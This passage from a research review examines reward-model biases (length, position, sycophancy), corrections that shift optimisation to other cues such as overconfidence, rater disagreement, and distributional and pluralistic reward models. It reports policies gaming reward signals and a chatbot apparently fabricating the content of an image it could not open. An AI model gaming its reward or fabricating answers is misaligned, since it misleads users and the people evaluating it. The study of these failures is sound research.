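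| Skywork, 8 billion, based on Qwen | 24% | 4% |

All five models sometimes abandoned a correct answer when the user suggested a wrong one. The last column shows how often each model rejected a correct suggestion after choosing the same answer unprompted, which sycophancy can't explain. The DeBERTa model did this 40% of the time, so much of its apparent sycophancy may be instability when the prompt changes. The AllenAI model almost never did, so its 58% rate of abandoning correct answers is a much clearer sign of deference to the user.

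Fein and colleagues also report two biases that audits of reward models had largely overlooked. Scores depended on where an answer appeared in a list of options, with differences of 2% to 28% between positions. Scores also rose or fell with how closely a response resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged about 0.1 but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

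### Removing one bias

The simplest remedy for length bias is to reduce the score by an amount that grows with length. Shinoda and colleagues compared two versions of this remedy on RM-Bench, which has easy pairs, where the better answer is more elaborate in style, and hard pairs, where the better answer is plainer.

| FsfairX | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall, including normal pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
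| Unchanged | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length removed | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

The last method estimates the score that length alone would predict and subtracts it. This left overall accuracy unchanged but reversed the bias, so the model now failed on pairs in which the better answer was the more elaborate one. Testing only the hard pairs would have shown a large improvement and missed this failure.

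Such corrections also affect the policy. Shinoda and colleagues used FsfairX to label pairs for training a version of Llama 3. The policy's answers were a fifth longer than the original model's when trained with the unchanged scores, and slightly shorter when trained with the fixed penalty. The penalty lowered the policy's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 49.7% to 46.9%, but raised its length-adjusted win rate from 37.8% to 44.0%. Whether the penalty improved the policy depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers reflects their content.

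Edits inside the model can avoid these trade-offs, sometimes because they have little effect. Shinoda and colleagues set neurons associated with five stylistic cues to their typical activity, but FsfairX's accuracy on pairs where the preferred response was shorter rose only from 77.9% to 78.0%. When Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from the DeBERTa model, the correlation between its scores and length on RewardBench2 fell from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on the benchmark across the five models fell by less than one point.

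The same kind of edit failed for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks. For stated confidence, removing the relevant directions raised the correlation between stated confidence and correctness in one Skywork model's scores from 0.18 to 0.39, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. Partial removal avoided that drop.

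A correction can fix one problem and cause others. Lamparth and colleagues tested the length penalty described earlier on a small Llama policy and a Skywork reward model. The penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also raised the policy's stated confidence from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions from 56% to 41%. Stated confidence also became less predictive of whether an answer was correct. Policies trained without the penalty showed none of these changes, so the penalty caused them.

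Lamparth and colleagues conclude that optimisation moved from length to confidence, since hedging takes words and reward models give it lower scores anyway. But the small rise in confidence can't by itself explain a 15-point loss of accuracy. The penalty may also have removed useful content, which they would classify as overcorrection. Their experiment shows that both confidence and accuracy changed, but not that one change caused the other.

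Other cues could take over in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty could favour sycophancy. In their training experiment, however, sycophancy didn't change significantly.

Standard tests of reward models can miss all of this because they use a fixed set of responses, while a policy produces new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias to another cue or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. In their proof, the same corrected reward model produces all three outcomes, depending on the starting policy.

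They also found a practical example in a published method that removes the estimated effect of length. The method cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 when all prompts were pooled. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction, and in three of them this penalty was stronger than the original bias for or against length. The correlation within prompts is the one that affects a policy, because a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt.

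To detect substitution, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train a policy or select its answers, then measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy along with quality. The published results for the 30 corrections they surveyed aren't enough to rule out substitution in any of them. Twelve were reported to improve policies, but without measurements of the other cues. Liu and colleagues come closer with a method that corrects several cues at once. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the resulting policies less verbose, less sycophantic and similar in quality. But their main evaluation of these policies doesn't measure expressed confidence, which increased when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

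## Reward models tested against several raters' labels

Conflicting labels should pull a reward margin towards zero, so a small margin might indicate that people disagree about a pair. If it does, a developer can find contested responses without paying several raters to judge each one. Testing this requires pairs that several people have judged, such as those in MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

### Margins on divided pairs

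For each dataset, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. Some models learned only the majority's choice on each pair, while others learned from every rater's label. The table shows the Bradley–Terry models' confidence, which is the average probability they gave to the response they scored higher. The lowest possible value is 50%.

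| Pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most raters called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |

Training on every label lowered the reward models' confidence both on pairs where raters diverged and on pairs with a clear preference, as expected when minority labels stay in the data. But Zhang and colleagues report that the models favoured one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on clear ones, whether or not they were trained on every label.

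That description is too strong for one of their models, which predicted HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly from aggregated labels. The average gap between the scores it predicted for the two responses was 1.57 on pairs with a clear preference, 0.86 on ties and 1.22 on diverging pairs, about halfway between the other two. Where raters strongly preferred opposite responses, the gap was 1.34.

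Zhang and colleagues then used small margins to detect these strongly divided pairs. They measured detection by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random divided pair as more likely to be divided than a random other pair. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it scored 0.482 and 0.489. Two larger public reward models also scored below 0.5 on MultiPref, with 0.494 for a Skywork model and 0.400 for Nvidia's Nemotron.

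Strongly divided pairs make up 11% of MultiPref, so its test set probably contains about 55 of them. With so few, an AUROC near 0.5 is uncertain by about 0.08 either way, and most of these results are compatible with chance. Nemotron's 0.400 is harder to attribute to chance, and suggests that this model gives divided pairs larger margins than other pairs.

A reward model can have an AUROC near 0.5 even if it has learned how raters split. In the earlier uniform dataset, where every pair splits the population 84 to 16, a perfect reward model gives all pairs the same margin, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. In the mixed dataset of unanimous and random choices, a perfect model reaches about 0.94. How well margins can detect disagreement therefore depends on how much the split varies between pairs.

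Margins also fail to detect disagreement because they don't distinguish indifference from strong, opposing preferences. Suppose 60% of raters give length a weight of +2 and 40% give it −2. If one answer is a quarter of a unit longer, raters have only weak preferences, and the longer answer wins 52% of the time. If it is two units longer, nearly all raters have a firm preference, and it wins 60% of the time. A reward model that fits both shares gives the first pair a margin of 0.10 and the second a margin of 0.39, so the pair with the more serious disagreement has the larger margin. Such cases could be common, since verbosity is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

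### Judges that pick a winner anyway

Many developers evaluate chatbots by asking a language model to choose the better of two responses or declare a tie. Zhang and colleagues gave such a judge a prompt from Chatbot Arena's automatic benchmark and counted how often it named a winner.

| Pairs | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear preference | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most raters called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
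| All diverging pairs | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Strong preferences in opposite directions | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge recognised some ties, but it picked a winner about as often on strongly divided pairs as on pairs with a clear preference. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since the judge was asked which response was better, not whether people would agree. It becomes a problem when a benchmark adds up these verdicts, because a chatbot that consistently takes one defensible approach can lose points every time.

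On MultiPref's diverging pairs with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, responses that complied with the request beat refusals 68% of the time and lost 18% of the time. When both responses were refusals, those that flatly stated an inability to help lost 71% of the time, while those that encouraged the user to seek professional help won 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also looked at ambiguous requests, where a judge using a ten-point scale gave an average of 8.5 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to those that asked the user for clarification.

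### A spread of scores for each response

A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one score. In the simpler of two versions by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the spread is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. Training needs only ordinary comparisons, with no rater identities and no more than one label per pair.

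Single choices can reveal the spread of a response's scores. For example, a bland response (σ = 0.5) and a divisive one (σ = 3) might both have a mean score of 0. Raters compare each of them with a strong response (mean 2) and a weak one (mean −2), both with σ = 0.5. The bland response loses to the strong one and beats the weak one, each more than 99% of the time. The divisive response beats the strong one 26% of the time and loses to the weak one 26% of the time. Both have an average win rate of 50%, so they have the same Borda count and a Bradley–Terry model would score them equally. The distributional model can separate them by the divisive response's unexpected wins and losses. In practice, it has to find this pattern across responses with similar representations.

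The spread (σ) reflects every kind of hidden context, so it can be as large for a response that confuses raters as for one that divides them into groups with opposing views.

To measure hidden context across a dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues use a version of r², the share of variation explained in ordinary regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within responses).

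They tested it on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, where the hidden context includes whether a rater was judging helpfulness or harmlessness. When they trained on each kind of data separately, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness and 0.77 for harmlessness. When they trained on both together, it fell to 0.53. For their second version, which gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, r² fell from 0.63 and 0.53 with separate training to 0.41 with combined training.

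The fall in r² is good evidence that the method detects a large conflict between labelling instructions. Its exact values are less informative, since the two versions of the method give 0.89 and 0.63 for the same helpfulness labels. An r² of 0.89 would also imply that two raters agree on about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, if the means are normally distributed and all responses have the same spread, which is far above the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowd workers. Part of the gap may arise because raters compare two responses to the same prompt, which differ less than randomly chosen responses do.

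Knowing the spread lets a developer penalise divisive responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model trained on the mixed data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
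|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, scored by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Several fixed scores, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Several fixed scores, scored by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the developer used the spread of the predicted scores. The spread is useful here because a helpful answer to a harmful request follows one set of instructions and violates the other, so its predicted scores vary widely.

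The same penalty could harm a minority. In the Pell Grant example, the information is worth −1 unit to 80% of users and g units to the others. If the model learned the true mean and spread of these values, the 1st percentile would be about −1.7 − 0.73g, so the information would score lower the more it helped low-income students.

### Learning from the strength of preferences

The distributional model by Zhang and colleagues also predicts how strongly raters will prefer a response, by converting the difference between the two rewards into a label. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 a slight preference, and anything larger a significant preference. The model can predict what share of raters will choose each label from the mean and spread of the difference. This table shows the calculation for two pairs whose average difference is zero.

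| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 0.1% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 16% | 13% |
| Tie | 68% | 13% |
| B slightly better | 16% | 13% |
| B significantly better | 0.1% | 31% |

Binary labels would split 50 to 50 in both cases. With graded labels, the indifferent pair and the divided pair look completely different.

Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual and predicted shares. With q as the share of raters who gave a label and p as the predicted share,

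loss = sum over labels of q × log(q / p).

The model also accounts for raters' tendency to judge similar responses alike. During training, it treats the rewards of two responses as correlated when many raters called them a tie.

Graded labels alone aren't enough for a reward model to identify pairs that divide raters. The model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) learns the boundaries between labels from the data instead of fixing them in advance, and it predicts the strength of a preference to within one level about 85% of the time. But it gives each response a single score, so it predicts the same mix of labels for every pair with the same margin between scores. A pair with no preference among raters and a pair that splits them into two equally strong camps would both have a margin of zero.

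Zhang and colleagues flag a pair of responses as divided when the two spreads are large compared with the gap between the two means. They also trained a classifier on HelpSteer2 to predict how many raters will give a response each score from 1 to 5. It flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
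|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Siththaranjan and colleagues' normal version | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' normal version | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 scores | not applicable | not applicable | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The version that predicts a normal distribution of scores detected disagreement better than any single-score model, without losing accuracy. Modelling the spread seems to matter, because richer labels can't fully explain the improvement. The models that predicted HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores as single numbers still had an AUROC of only about 0.48 for detecting disagreement.

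An AUROC of 0.615 is still weak for practical use. If the detector's scores for strongly divided pairs and for other pairs are each normally distributed with equal variance, flagging the tenth of MultiPref pairs it rates most divisive would miss more than 80% of the strongly divided pairs. About one in five of the flagged pairs would be strongly divided, compared with one in nine overall.

The earlier version's accuracy on MultiPref was close to chance. The method probably isn't inherently flawed, since it matched a standard reward model's accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness data. One possible cause is the loss, which lets the model reduce the penalty for a wrong ranking by widening the spread instead of correcting the means. The loss also ignores ties and preference strength, the labels that best separate indifference from conflict.

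Zhang and colleagues suggest using these models to find benchmark prompts with no agreed best response. They applied their classifier to WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 prompts the classifier rated most divisive. On 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and WildBench's judge always preferred the response that complied. On six others, a chatbot asked for clarification, and that response lost in five of the six cases.

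Some of these disputes concern accuracy rather than taste. One prompt linked to a picture of an integral and asked for a solution. GPT-4 Turbo said it couldn't view images and asked the user to type out the integral, and the judge gave it a 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet thanked the user for the image and stated an integral, and the judge gave it an 8. If Claude couldn't open the link either, the judge gave the higher score to a response that made up the problem.

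### Sets of reward models

A developer who trains one policy still gets one style of answer, even with a spread of scores. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the models that score A higher should have 75% of the total weight. The developer can then train one policy on each reward model and either show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or pick a policy at random according to the weights.

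This method requires several labels per pair but no rater identities. The set of reward models can be fairly small. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the average squared error in the predicted shares would be at most 1/(4k), so copying 25 raters would give a typical error of no more than 10 percentage points. Since nobody can observe a rater's complete preferences, Halpern and colleagues build the set one model at a time. The first model learns the share of raters who chose each response, and each later model learns the error left by the ones before it. After adding a model, they adjust the weights of all the models in the set.

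Sets of eight reward models were trained on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. On held-out prompts, as few as two to four models together predicted the share of raters who preferred each response better than the best possible single model that always picks the majority's choice.

That benchmark is easy to beat on MultiPref, where the majority's average share was only 63%. The single model is scored as if it predicted 100% for the majority, so its average squared error is at least 0.137. Predicting 50% for every pair gives an error of at most 0.065. Two equally weighted reward models that always disagreed would make this prediction without distinguishing the pairs that divide people from the rest. A stricter test would compare the sets with the probabilities predicted by one Bradley–Terry model trained on every label.

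Halpern and colleagues also found that the models in each set ranked new responses differently, so the models aren't copies of one another. However, their differences may not match those between real raters. Each pair has only four labels, so some of the error that each later model learns is sampling noise.

The labels can't identify the real groups of raters. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Raters in both populations split evenly on every pair, but the favourites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second. A set of reward models could match how raters split on every pair and still lead the developer to offer an answer that is nobody's first choice. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that solving this would require more informative questions,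 such as asking raters to rank several responses or pick the best.

Matching the shares also preserves raters' mistakes. If 40% of raters prefer a long answer because they miss an error in it, reward models with 40% of the weight should score it higher too. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove extreme models with a limited loss of calibration, but a mistake this common wouldn't make a model look extreme.

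### Terms for individual raters

When a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can estimate what each rater favours. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add this to direct preference optimization (DPO), though they note that the same term would work in a reward model. The developer first declares an attribute that a program can read from each response, such as length. Let δ be 1 for a response with the attribute and 0 for one without it. For rater k,

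P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B) + θ_k(δ_A − δ_B)).

The rater's personal term θ_k accounts for some of the attribute's effect on their choices, so the shared reward r captures less of it. The term drops out when both responses have the attribute or both lack it.

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on synthetic labels with known biases. They ended each response with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who mostly favoured women's names and names common among Black people, though a third leaned the other way on race. Ordinary training raised a small policy's probability of signing with a woman's name from 50% to 96%, compared with 54% when the personal terms were included. The estimated terms correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race.

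A single term for all raters worked almost as well on the policy, leaving the probability at 55%. The policy isn't given the rater's identity, so only the bias that raters share can affect it. Rater identities were therefore unnecessary for removing the shared bias, but they did reveal the disagreement. With a single term, predictions of how the dissenting third would vote on race were no better than chance.

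On MultiPref, which has real raters, Ferrara and colleagues called a response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one. Long responses won about 73% of the comparisons that included one. Ordinary training made a small policy's answers 96 tokens longer, and the personal terms removed about half of that increase. It is unclear whether half is the right amount, since some of the longer answers may have been better.

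A developer can't tell from the labels whether a preference that every rater shares is a bias or a sign of quality. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising every rater's term for an attribute such as length by the same amount, and lowering the attribute's value in the shared reward to match, leaves the predicted probability of every choice unchanged. The developer can still estimate how much more one rater favours length than another, provided that chains of shared comparisons connect the raters. By default, the method keeps the attribute about as common as it was in the starting model, so any bias that model already had remains.

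The method also misses any attribute the developer doesn't declare. When Ferrara and colleagues declared only one of the two attributes in the signatures, the other bias stayed in the policy and the method removed only part of the declared one. Estimating each rater's bias also raises privacy concerns, and they recommend treating both the rater identifiers and the estimates as personal data.

Declaring depth would reveal the two camps in the earlier example, who have opposite tastes in technical depth, because their terms would differ by 4. The fitted weight on length would rise from 0.21 to its true value of 0.5, since strong views on depth would no longer mask it. But the shared reward would still give depth no weight. To serve both camps, the developer would have to tell the policy which camp a user belongs to or train a separate policy for each. The camps would stay hidden if the developer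 had no program that could measure depth.
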